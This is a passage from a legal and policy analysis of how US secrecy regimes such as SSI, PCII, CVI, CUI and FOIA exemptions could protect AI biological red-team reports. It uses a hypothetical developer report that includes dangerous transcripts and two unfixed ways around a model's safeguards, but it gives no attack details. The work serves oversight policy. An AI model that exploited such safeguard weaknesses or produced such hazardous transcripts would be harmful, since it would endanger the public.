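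The order promises "appropriate confidentiality" for the models themselves, along with safeguards such as intellectual property protection and limits on use and disclosure. It does not name a CUI category, a FOIA exemption or a withholding statute. The promise could count as an assurance of privacy, which would support an Exemption 4 claim. But the order states that it creates no legally enforceable rights, so a developer could not sue under it if an agency broke the promise.

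A classified benchmark also creates a practical difficulty. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's briefing, advises developers to consider whether their staff will need security clearances. It also warns that companies that stay out of the voluntary framework may find it harder to win government contracts or to be chosen for early access to other companies' models.

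The order directs the Treasury, working with the National Security Agency and CISA, to set up a clearinghouse with industry to validate software vulnerabilities and coordinate the distribution of fixes. It creates no comparable body for biological weaknesses in AI models.

The framework's terms might have filled some of these gaps, but the White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). An official had said in August that it was final, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported. Participating developers have presumably seen the confidentiality terms, but outside evaluators, journalists and potential FOIA requesters could not check them.

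### The September accord and the task force

The next agreement did cover biology. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, in areas that include biosecurity and chemical threats. The accord also provides for an internal team to check that the controls work, outside audits, and oversight by each company's board.

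It is voluntary, and most of the findings it produces would stay inside the companies or with their auditors. The public could not use FOIA to obtain an auditor's biological report that never reached an agency, because FOIA applies to agency records. To keep the report private, the company would have to rely on its contract with the auditor and ordinary trade-secret law.

The administration met the companies again on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as taking part. They agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aimed to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. None of the commitments in CNA's account requires a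 company to send biological results to the government.

Reporting could still become compulsory. In October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* cites media reports that the task force's charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. If laboratories also had to report successful attempts by their own testers, the notifications would contain one of the most hazardous parts of a red-team report.

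RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the group used its first meeting to ask the President's science advisers to examine biosecurity and dual-use applications, among other risks. These are requests for study, and neither account describes how the government would protect the notifications. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. Congressional authority also matters for secrecy, because a task force cannot enact an Exemption 3 statute.

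### What developers publish themselves

Developers already publish some biological findings in system cards, the documents released with a new model that describe its capabilities and safety tests. A system card typically reports whether the model reached the company's danger threshold, the kinds of biological tests used, and summary scores. Developers generally leave out hazardous questions and their answers, full transcripts of dangerous conversations, and working methods for bypassing the model's safeguards.

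This division is roughly what a report's contents would suggest, but the developer makes it, and readers cannot check whether a passage was removed for being dangerous or for being embarrassing. CAISI's tests could provide a comparison, but its May 2026 announcement gives only the number of evaluations, with no results for individual models.

A company that has published a score in a system card can no longer claim under FOIA Exemption 4 that the score is confidential, but it can still make that claim for the unpublished transcripts behind the score. An agency that receives the full report therefore has to compare it with the public version before deciding what to withhold.

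### The 2024 plan for a clearinghouse

The most detailed plan for a protected channel dates from June 2024, when the Biden reporting duty was still in force. O'Brien and colleagues proposed that Congress set up an office to receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass them to the agencies best placed to respond. They based the plan loosely on coordinated vulnerability disclosure in computer security, in which someone who finds a flaw reports it privately so that others can repair it before it becomes public.

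Interviews and research suggested several reasons why people might withhold a finding. Companies feared that a leak would expose trade secrets or damage their reputation. Testers could break the law by confirming a dangerous capability, for example by making a controlled substance to see whether a model's instructions worked. Employees and contracted evaluators had often signed non-disclosure agreements and had no specific whistleblower protection. Independent researchers had no clear place to send a report.

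The proposed office would have about 15 staff and cost about $8 million a year. It would handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year, at first mostly from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models. Candidates to host it included BIS, the AI Safety Institute, CISA and the Energy Department. One argument for CISA was that its parent department, DHS, can exempt its advisory committees from the usual open-meeting rules, so a group that included company staff could discuss a finding in private.

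In the plan's hypothetical biological case, researchers find that an improved open-source design tool meaningfully helps with designing pathogens. They report this to the office, which sends the report to a working group led by the Defense Department or HHS. The lead agency checks the finding in a military biology laboratory and brings in other experts, including staff from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the State Department and NIH. Later, agencies work with companies that make synthetic DNA to improve the screening of orders.

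In this case, the government might also need to tell private DNA companies enough for them to change their screening, but PCII's rules allow access only to government staff and contractors. If the office used those rules, it would have to write a less detailed version for the companies.

The plan borrows its legal protections from several existing systems. The first is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encouraged companies to share signs of computer attacks with the government and each other. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to copy CISA's online reporting form and the Act's protection from liability. The Act also exempted the shared information from FOIA, so a similar law for AI could give the government a legal basis for withholding reports. To write such a law, Congress would have to define a dangerous AI capability. Many of the experts interviewed for the plan thought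 existing definitions were too vague. O'Brien and colleagues warn that companies unsure of the definition might report too much, or too little if they feared that a report would fall outside the legal protections.

The plan relies on Exemption 4 to protect trade secrets. It describes the exemption as covering information that could harm a company's competitive position or business interests, and cites a 2004 Justice Department guide. But the Supreme Court had discarded the competitive-harm test five years before the plan appeared.

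A more serious difficulty with using Exemption 4 this way is that the plan excludes the clearest trade secrets from what companies submit. It sensibly tells them not to submit their model architecture, training data or training techniques, because thieves would want them and the government does not need them. The remaining material includes the capability tests, their results and the planned safety measures. A company could still call these commercial, but a requester would have more room to dispute it.

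The plan suggests handling rules for sharing within government and beyond, with PCII as the stricter option and the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels showing how widely recipients may share something, as a looser one. It also refers to NIST's security controls in connection with CUI. PCII would fit poorly with the plan's preferred system of compulsory reports, because the 2002 Act protects only voluntary submissions about infrastructure.

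If Congress did not make reporting compulsory, the plan would use written agreements like those DHS already signs with companies and other agencies. The company would promise complete and accurate information. In return, the agencies would promise to keep it secure, use it only for agreed purposes, report breaches and follow set procedures for FOIA requests. An agreement cannot create a FOIA exemption, so the list of automatically exempt information that O'Brien and colleagues suggest including could only record which exemptions the parties expect to apply.

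They also considered an office outside government, modelled on Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center, which helps coordinate reports of software flaws. The office could start work without a new law and might hire experts more easily. FOIA would not normally apply to its files, but once it sent a report to a federal agency, the agency's copy would still need an exemption.

To guard against theft, the plan calls for extremely strong security and recommends that the office collect only what it needs to send each report to the right agency. But its list of report contents includes a full account of a model's dangerous-capability tests and results, along with current incident response plans. The office could reduce the risk by leaving the test answers and transcripts with the developer and asking to see them only when an agency needed to check a finding.

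## Which protections would carry over to an AI biological report

Suppose a developer switches off the safeguards on an unreleased model and tests it with people who have no laboratory training. They write plans for a harmless procedure that stands in for a dangerous one, half with the model's help and half with only the internet. Specialists score the plans, and the group with the model does much better. A good plan is weaker evidence than successful laboratory work, but the developer would have to take the result seriously.

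This invented developer writes a 100-page report in the usual five parts. The conclusion takes up one page and the methods and scores 14. The next 20 pages contain the test questions and reference answers, which a university laboratory wrote under contract. Another 60 pages are transcripts, and specialists think the model's answers on 15 of them are both correct and dangerous. The last five pages describe two ways around the safeguards planned for the model's release, neither of which the developer has fixed yet. About 40 pages are therefore hazardous, while the other 60 are commercially sensitive, embarrassing or harmless. The developer sends the whole report to CAISI under a voluntary agreement.

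### Would the report qualify today?

The report would almost certainly not be SSI. The Code of Federal Regulations limits SSI to information that someone obtained or developed while conducting security activities, and nearly all the types it lists concern transport. The Department of Transportation's parallel rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), defines the type that sounds like a red-team report, the vulnerability assessment, as an examination of the security of a transport asset, such as an airport, ship or pipeline, or of a related computer system.

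CAISI could ask TSA to designate the report as SSI, but the request would probably fail because nobody obtained or developed the report while protecting transport. The request would have some basis, since SSI can include confidential business information.

CVI fits no better. The eCFR defines it as a fixed list of records from a programme for chemical facilities. Even a report on chemical weapons would fall outside it, because the report would describe an AI model rather than a chemical facility. The access rules are just as narrow. The 2016 guidance *Evaluating Need to Know for Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* refers to people who carry out, supervise or train for "chemical facility security activities". The programme has also lapsed.

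The developer would have a stronger argument for PCII protection. The report is voluntary under the Department of Homeland Security's rule because the department did not use legal authority to obtain it. But the developer would probably have to send the report to the PCII programme office as well as to CAISI, because a copy sent to CAISI counts only if someone there is authorised to receive submissions.

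The information must also be "related to the security of critical infrastructure". The examples in the definition all concern attacks on infrastructure, or its ability to resist and recover from them, whereas this report concerns harm to people. The developer could argue that an outbreak would overwhelm hospitals, which are critical infrastructure, and a sympathetic official might accept this because "related to" is a loose phrase. But if this indirect effect on hospitals were enough, almost any serious danger to the public would qualify.

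The developer could argue instead that the model is itself critical infrastructure and that red-teaming is a security test of it. This argument is difficult to make because the legal test is how much damage the country would suffer if the system stopped working. Losing an unreleased model would do very little damage, and the danger comes from the model working well. The argument would be stronger if hospitals or power companies later came to depend on the model, because a "protected system" can include software that affects whether an infrastructure facility can operate. The five pages on safeguards might then qualify.

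The developer could also claim protection for the other 95 pages as background to those five, because PCII includes any material "reasonably necessary to explain" the protected information or put it in context. For the unreleased model, the office would probably refuse the whole submission. The developer would lose little by submitting the report, since it could get it back if the office rejected it.

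CUI can cover any subject, but *Purpose and scope*, the opening section of the CUI rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, bars agencies from creating their own controls. CAISI therefore cannot create a "biological hazard" marking just because its staff are worried about the report. It would need a category on the CUI registry, and three look possible from their names.

Proprietary business information is the best fit, because the Trade Secrets Act could provide the legal basis. The methods, scores and safeguard weaknesses would probably qualify. The case for protecting the questions and answers would be weaker if the university laboratory kept the rights to them and had no commercial use for them.

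Federal information-security law mainly covers computer systems that agencies run or that others run for them. The developer's safeguards fall outside both groups, so the information systems vulnerability category may not cover the two ways around them, though its name seems to fit. Such a law might support control if the government were using the same model.

Export control might cover some of the reference answers and dangerous transcripts, because export law restricts certain technical information about biology. Someone with the right expertise would have to check each passage, though, and material already in textbooks or journals generally isn't restricted. Of the three categories, only export control depends much on how dangerous the information is.

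CAISI could therefore probably mark much of its copy as CUI today, mainly because it is business information.

### A new statute copied from each regime

Congress could solve the eligibility problem by copying one of the regimes and changing its subject to AI biological testing. The table shows what the report would get from each copy, assuming Congress kept the original's strengths and faults. The SSI, PCII and CVI copies would cite Exemption 3, as any new withholding statute must. CUI is harder to copy because it depends on other laws. Its column assumes a short statute that would create a new CUI Basic category by making CAISI responsible for protecting these reports.

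| | SSI copy | PCII copy | CVI copy | CUI copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the existing regime cover the report? | No | Probably not | No | In part |
| Who decides what is protected? | The agency, mostly by listing types in advance | The developer applies and a programme office decides | The agency, by listing types in advance | Any authorised holder, within the new category |
| Whom do the rules bind? | Developers, evaluators and others, according to their work | Government staff and contractors | Anyone with a need to know, and anyone who obtains a copy and should know what it is | Agencies, and outsiders who sign an agreement |
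| Who may see it? | People with a need to know, including private engineers | Trained government staff and contractors with a need to know | Trained users with a need to know, including private engineers | Anyone with a lawful government purpose |
| Can the agency withhold it from the public? | Yes | Yes, including the developer's name | Yes | Only if a FOIA exemption applies |
| Can anyone use it against the developer? | Yes | Not directly in civil cases or for other regulation, but prosecutors can | Yes, to enforce the programme, but rarely in other cases | Yes |
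| What does a breach cost? | Civil penalty or staff discipline | Up to a year in prison for federal staff | Civil penalty or staff discipline | Staff discipline or a contract claim |
| When does protection end? | When the agency decides, with a review of older records on request | When the developer asks, or if the information was already public | No set date | On a set date or event, or when the agency decides |

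### Requests for the report

If a journalist requested the report under FOIA today, CAISI would have to review it under Exemption 4. If the developer had already published the conclusion in a system card, CAISI would have to release that page. It could probably withhold the safeguard weaknesses, but it would have to justify doing so on the grounds that they are commercial information, however dangerous their release would be. Marking the report as CUI would not change this.

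Under a rule modeled on SSI or CVI, CAISI could remove the hazardous pages and release the rest, provided that Congress or the agency had listed the types of protected information narrowly. If they had listed "AI biological test reports" as a single type, all 100 pages would be withheld. A rule modeled on PCII would probably have that result in any case, because it would protect the developer's whole submission.

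CAISI then repeats the experiment with its own staff, and the journalist asks for those results too. A protection modeled on SSI would cover them, because SSI includes information that the government develops or obtains. A protection modeled on PCII would cover a government document only to the extent that it drew on the developer's submission. CAISI's independent test might not draw on that submission at all, although its transcripts could be just as dangerous.

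The next request comes from a university biologist who thinks the specialists have misjudged the transcripts and wants to check them. Under rules copied from PCII, CAISI could show them to her only if she became a government contractor and signed a non-disclosure agreement. Rules copied from SSI would be more flexible. The Code of Federal Regulations allows TSA to disclose particular records, on conditions it sets, if it decides in writing that this would not harm transport security. Anyone who receives the records becomes a covered person. Under an equivalent rule, CAISI could let the biologist read the 60 pages of transcripts, and she would have a legal duty to protect them.

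To read a CVI copy, the biologist would have to train as an authorised user, and CAISI would have to approve her work. A reader who accepts a document under the standard CVI cover sheet, which cites the Code of Federal Regulations, also agrees to its handling terms and gets immediate access to that document alone. Access to one document would suit the biologist's request, since she has no use for the pages on safeguards. If the copy were marked CUI, CAISI could share the transcripts with her if her review served a lawful government purpose, but only a signed agreement would bind her.

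A foreign government's AI institute wants the questions and answers so that it can run the same test on another company's model. There would be almost no way to share a PCII copy for this purpose. The Department of Homeland Security's rule permits disclosure to help a foreign government investigate or prosecute a crime, if a US law-enforcement official coordinates it, but has no similar provision for scientific cooperation. The CUI rule allows sharing with foreign bodies, under an agreement where feasible.

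None of the four would be easy to enforce abroad, and CAISI might also need an export licence, an issue officials encountered with the H5N1 papers. CAISI could avoid sending the most dangerous pages by keeping the reference answers and scoring the responses of the foreign institute's model itself. The questions and responses would still need protection.

### A leak, an enforcement case and a breach

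A CAISI official believes that the developer will release the model without fixing the safeguards, and gives the conclusion and the five pages on weaknesses to a reporter. If the new statute left the ban on disclosure to a regulation, as the SSI statute does, the official could use the defence that worked for air marshal Robert MacLean. If the ban were in the statute, as with PCII, that defence would probably fail, and the official might face prison for a leak that was partly in the public interest.

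The result would be different if the source were one of the developer's own employees, because PCII's criminal penalty does not apply to private staff and a copy's CUI status would not extend to the developer's original. The developer would have to rely on its employment contract and trade-secret law. The rules for an SSI or CVI copy could bind the employee directly, which would protect the hazardous pages but could also help the developer silence someone with a legitimate warning.

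A new law could reduce this conflict by allowing employees to take the full report to a named government office, an inspector general or Congress. O'Brien and colleagues recommend sending such warnings to government staff who understand AI risk and know when to escalate them. They also point out that people who lack a trusted channel may go public too early and draw attention to a dangerous capability. A protected channel would give most employees a reason to try that safer route first, though it would not satisfy someone who thought the government was ignoring the problem.

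Suppose the developer does release the model and tells customers that its tests found no significant biological risk. A consumer-protection agency wants to use the report to prove that claim false. It could do so under rules modelled on SSI or CUI. Under rules modelled on CVI, the report could be used to enforce the AI reporting programme, but probably not in a consumer-protection case.

The agency could not use a copy submitted as PCII without the developer's written consent, but it could still demand the original under its own powers. The developer would probably object, and a court would have to decide whether PCII's limits extend to the developer's own copy. Criminal prosecutors would not face this obstacle. There is good reason to protect a company that reports a weakness candidly, but much less reason to protect one that misleads the public about the same weakness, so Congress could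 make an exception for cases about false public statements.

Finally, suppose an intruder copies the report from CAISI's server. If the report were held as PCII, the agency would normally have to tell the developer. The SSI and CVI rules require people who hold the information to report a disclosure to the government, but they do not require the government to warn the company. The CUI rule requires outside holders to report failures under their agreements, which would not help if the failure were CAISI's own.

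Warning the developer quickly about a theft would help with only some of the stolen pages. The developer could fix the two safeguard weaknesses or delay the release, but the thief would still have the correct reference answers and the 15 pages of dangerous transcripts.

### How a model finding differs from a weak fence

SSI, PCII and CVI mainly cover weaknesses in particular places and systems. A gap in a chemical plant's fence matters to the plant, its neighbours and anyone planning to attack it. Once the owner repairs the gap, a description of it loses most of its value. An attacker who reads about the gap still has to travel to the plant and get through the fence.

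A weakness in one model's safeguards may also exist in other companies' models. O'Brien and colleagues cite researchers who found a class of broadly applicable attacks on language models in 2023. If a developer fixes its own model but keeps the attack method secret, its competitors may remain vulnerable. PCII's access rules make it difficult to give competitors the warning they need. Companies also worry that sharing test results with competitors could break antitrust law, so a new statute would need to clearly permit this sharing.

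The capability can spread too. In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical biological case, a much wider group of people could produce a similar design tool within six to 12 months, and some might release it openly. Keeping the report on the first model secret would then protect little, and any officials responsible for vaccines or DNA screening who had not seen it would have had less time to prepare.

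Laboratory instructions can stay dangerous for much longer than a safeguard weakness. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* describes how al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, started an anthrax programme in 2001 after studying Western biomedical books and publications. The example shows that someone planning an attack may use ordinary scientific writing published for other purposes. The planned attack never happened, so the example is not evidence that reading was enough.

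Protecting the government's copy also solves only part of the problem, because the developer still has the model. A chemical company's report only describes a weakness, but anyone who can run the model without safeguards may be able to generate the dangerous transcripts again. Strict rules for CAISI's 100 pages would therefore do little good if the developer protected the model poorly. They would still be worthwhile, because copying and reading a document is much easier than stealing and running a large model.

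A statute written for chemical sites would treat all 100 pages of an AI biological report as one sensitive document, even though other developers and health officials may need to know its conclusion quickly.

### Can the law bind the developer?

The PCII and CUI rules mostly leave the developer free to do as it likes with its own copy. This is a serious gap, because the developer could ask the government to protect the report and then post all 100 pages online. It would have commercial reasons not to, but these might not deter a departing executive, a bankrupt company or a developer committed to open publication.

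A law that forbade this would raise a First Amendment problem, because the developer wrote most of the report and did not get it from the government. The government has more freedom to attach conditions to information it hands over. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court let a judge bar a newspaper from publishing information it obtained through pretrial discovery. The newspaper remained free to publish the same facts if it learned them another way. A developer's own test results are much more like facts learned another way.

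In a closer case from 1979, a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so the appeals court never decided whether the order was constitutional. Lawmakers could not assume that a law on biological findings would survive a constitutional challenge.

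Congress has restricted unclassified information in private hands. In 1980 it directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to prohibit unauthorised disclosure of Safeguards Information, which covers detailed security measures for nuclear material and the location of certain vital plant equipment. Under 42 U.S.C. § 2167, "any person, whether or not a licensee" who breaks the rules can face a civil penalty. The duty therefore applies to people and organisations outside the government, including contractors, former employees and nuclear companies with their own security plans.

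The section also limits the commission's power. The commission can prohibit a disclosure only if it could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage. It must apply the minimum restrictions needed and explain each rule to Congress, including why a narrower one would not be enough. Courts can review whether the section applies. The commission may not withhold the information from authorised congressional committees, and the section does not authorise it to hide the routes and quantities of certain nuclear shipments.

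An AI statute could copy these limits for the 40 hazardous pages. Safeguards Information is a weaker precedent on the constitutional question, because it concerns the protection of particular licensees and their material. A nuclear company needs the commission's permission to operate, but a developer does not need a licence to train a model. The reference answers are also general scientific knowledge, unlike the layout of a nuclear plant, which nobody can use to attack a different kind of target.

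The next section of the United States Code goes beyond individual sites. It lets the Secretary of Energy restrict some unclassified information on atomic weapon design, including information already declassified. To do so, the Secretary must find that its spread would significantly increase the likelihood of illegal weapons production, theft or sabotage. This section is the better precedent for protecting general knowledge, but it applies to atomic energy defence programmes. The government created or controlled much of the information in those programmes from the start, whereas biology developed largely in open universities and hospitals.

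A contract would be safer than a broad ban. CAISI could offer a developer access to government experts or protected test material in return for a promise to keep the hazardous pages confidential. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a memorandum of understanding can carry CUI terms, so the memoranda CAISI already uses could cover any material it sent to the developer. The developer's promise to protect its own pages would need a separate clause.

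A contract binds only developers that choose to sign, and careless developers may be the least likely to do so. A narrow statute could cover those that don't sign, though the government would have to show a judge why particular passages were dangerous rather than just label the whole report.

### Voluntary or compulsory filing

O'Brien and colleagues prefer compulsory reports, with deadlines and with penalties for missing or inaccurate reports. They point to a 2022 law that sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting certain cyber incidents. The advantage is that the government would hear from developers with something to hide. PCII's slow start also suggests that legal protection alone may not persuade many companies to volunteer.

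Requiring developers to report can make their reports less useful, however. A developer that expects trouble from a bad result may design an easier test or describe the result so cautiously that officials miss its importance.

Splitting the report into a required part and a voluntary part would answer much of this objection. The law could require the developer to submit its conclusion and enough of its methods for an expert to judge that conclusion, and let it volunteer the safeguard weaknesses under limits like PCII's. In the invented case, CAISI would receive 15 pages by law and could ask for the rest. The developer might still leave the worst weaknesses out of the voluntary part. CAISI could reduce that risk by testing some models itself and comparing its results with the developer's.

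### One store or several

With a single office, people who find a dangerous capability would know where to report it, companies would have one set of forms, and officials could notice when several models had the same weakness. For these reasons, O'Brien and colleagues favour one place to receive reports but would leave the response to specialist agencies.

The objection to a single store is that one intrusion could expose everything, which was the danger when someone got into the government's chemical-security system in 2024. Several smaller stores would limit the loss from a single breach. But each would need good security and trained staff, and agencies could easily end up sending one another extra copies.

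It would be better for the office to keep only the short conclusions and an index of where the other pages are, with developers storing those pages, so that no single archive is complete. A dishonest developer might alter or delete its copy, so the law should require it to keep the files for a fixed period. The developer could also give the office a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. This would reveal tampering but would not help if the developer lost the file.

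### Marking by page or by report

The marking rules for SSI and CVI are simple but crude. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), if a paper record contains CVI, every page must be marked, and the SSI rule is much the same. These rules would put a warning on all 100 pages of the invented report because of what is on 40 of them.

Page-by-page marking takes time and expertise, and reviewers may disagree. The university laboratory might consider 25 pages of transcripts dangerous where the developer's specialists found 15. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer and its contracted evaluators have no clear way to settle a dispute over severity. Pages that are harmless on their own can also reveal more together, especially if the scores show which steps the model helps with most.

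The developer can manage most of these problems by writing the five parts as separate files from the start. It can put the detailed scores with the hazardous material and leave only the averages in the methods section. Specialists then have to sort only the transcripts page by page. If they disagree, the stricter view should apply until a named government official decides. That official should have a deadline, so that a temporary restriction does not become permanent through neglect.

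### A fixed expiry date or periodic review

A fixed expiry date ends protection without anyone having to remember to act. Without one, a record may stay secret only because no official has time to review it. Under rules copied from PCII, an embarrassing result could stay secret after the model has been retired, or even after the company has closed.

But no single date would suit all five parts of the report, and a date could tempt someone to copy dangerous material and wait.

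The law could set a different release rule for each part of the report. The conclusion could become public when the developer releases the model, or after a year if the model is still unreleased. Protection for a safeguard weakness could end after two years, unless the developer or CAISI showed that the weakness could still be exploited in a model in use. The questions, answers and dangerous transcripts would have no automatic release date, but a biologist would review them every five years.

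Review can also begin before the report is finished. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* proposes assessing the hazard before a project starts, again early in the work, and once more at the end. Anyone who had to estimate a test's risk before seeing the results would find it harder to cite danger later as an excuse for hiding an awkward result.

### Protection after a programme ends

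Congress often gives a new programme an end date so that it must later consider whether the programme works. The lapse of the chemical-security programme shows the problem with giving the secrecy rules the same end date.

A new statute should therefore state that anything a developer submitted while the programme was running stays protected after it ends, including copies held by contractors and other private recipients. The Exemption 3 provision would also continue, so CAISI could still withhold old reports if it lost its power to demand new ones.

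The risk is that the files would stay secret after the staff who understood them had left. Congress might also have less reason to renew or repair the programme if the old records were safe without it. The statute could address the first risk by giving the agency a year after any lapse to sort its files. The agency would return or destroy what federal records law allowed, release the harmless parts, and transfer the rest to a named office with a budget for protecting and reviewing it.
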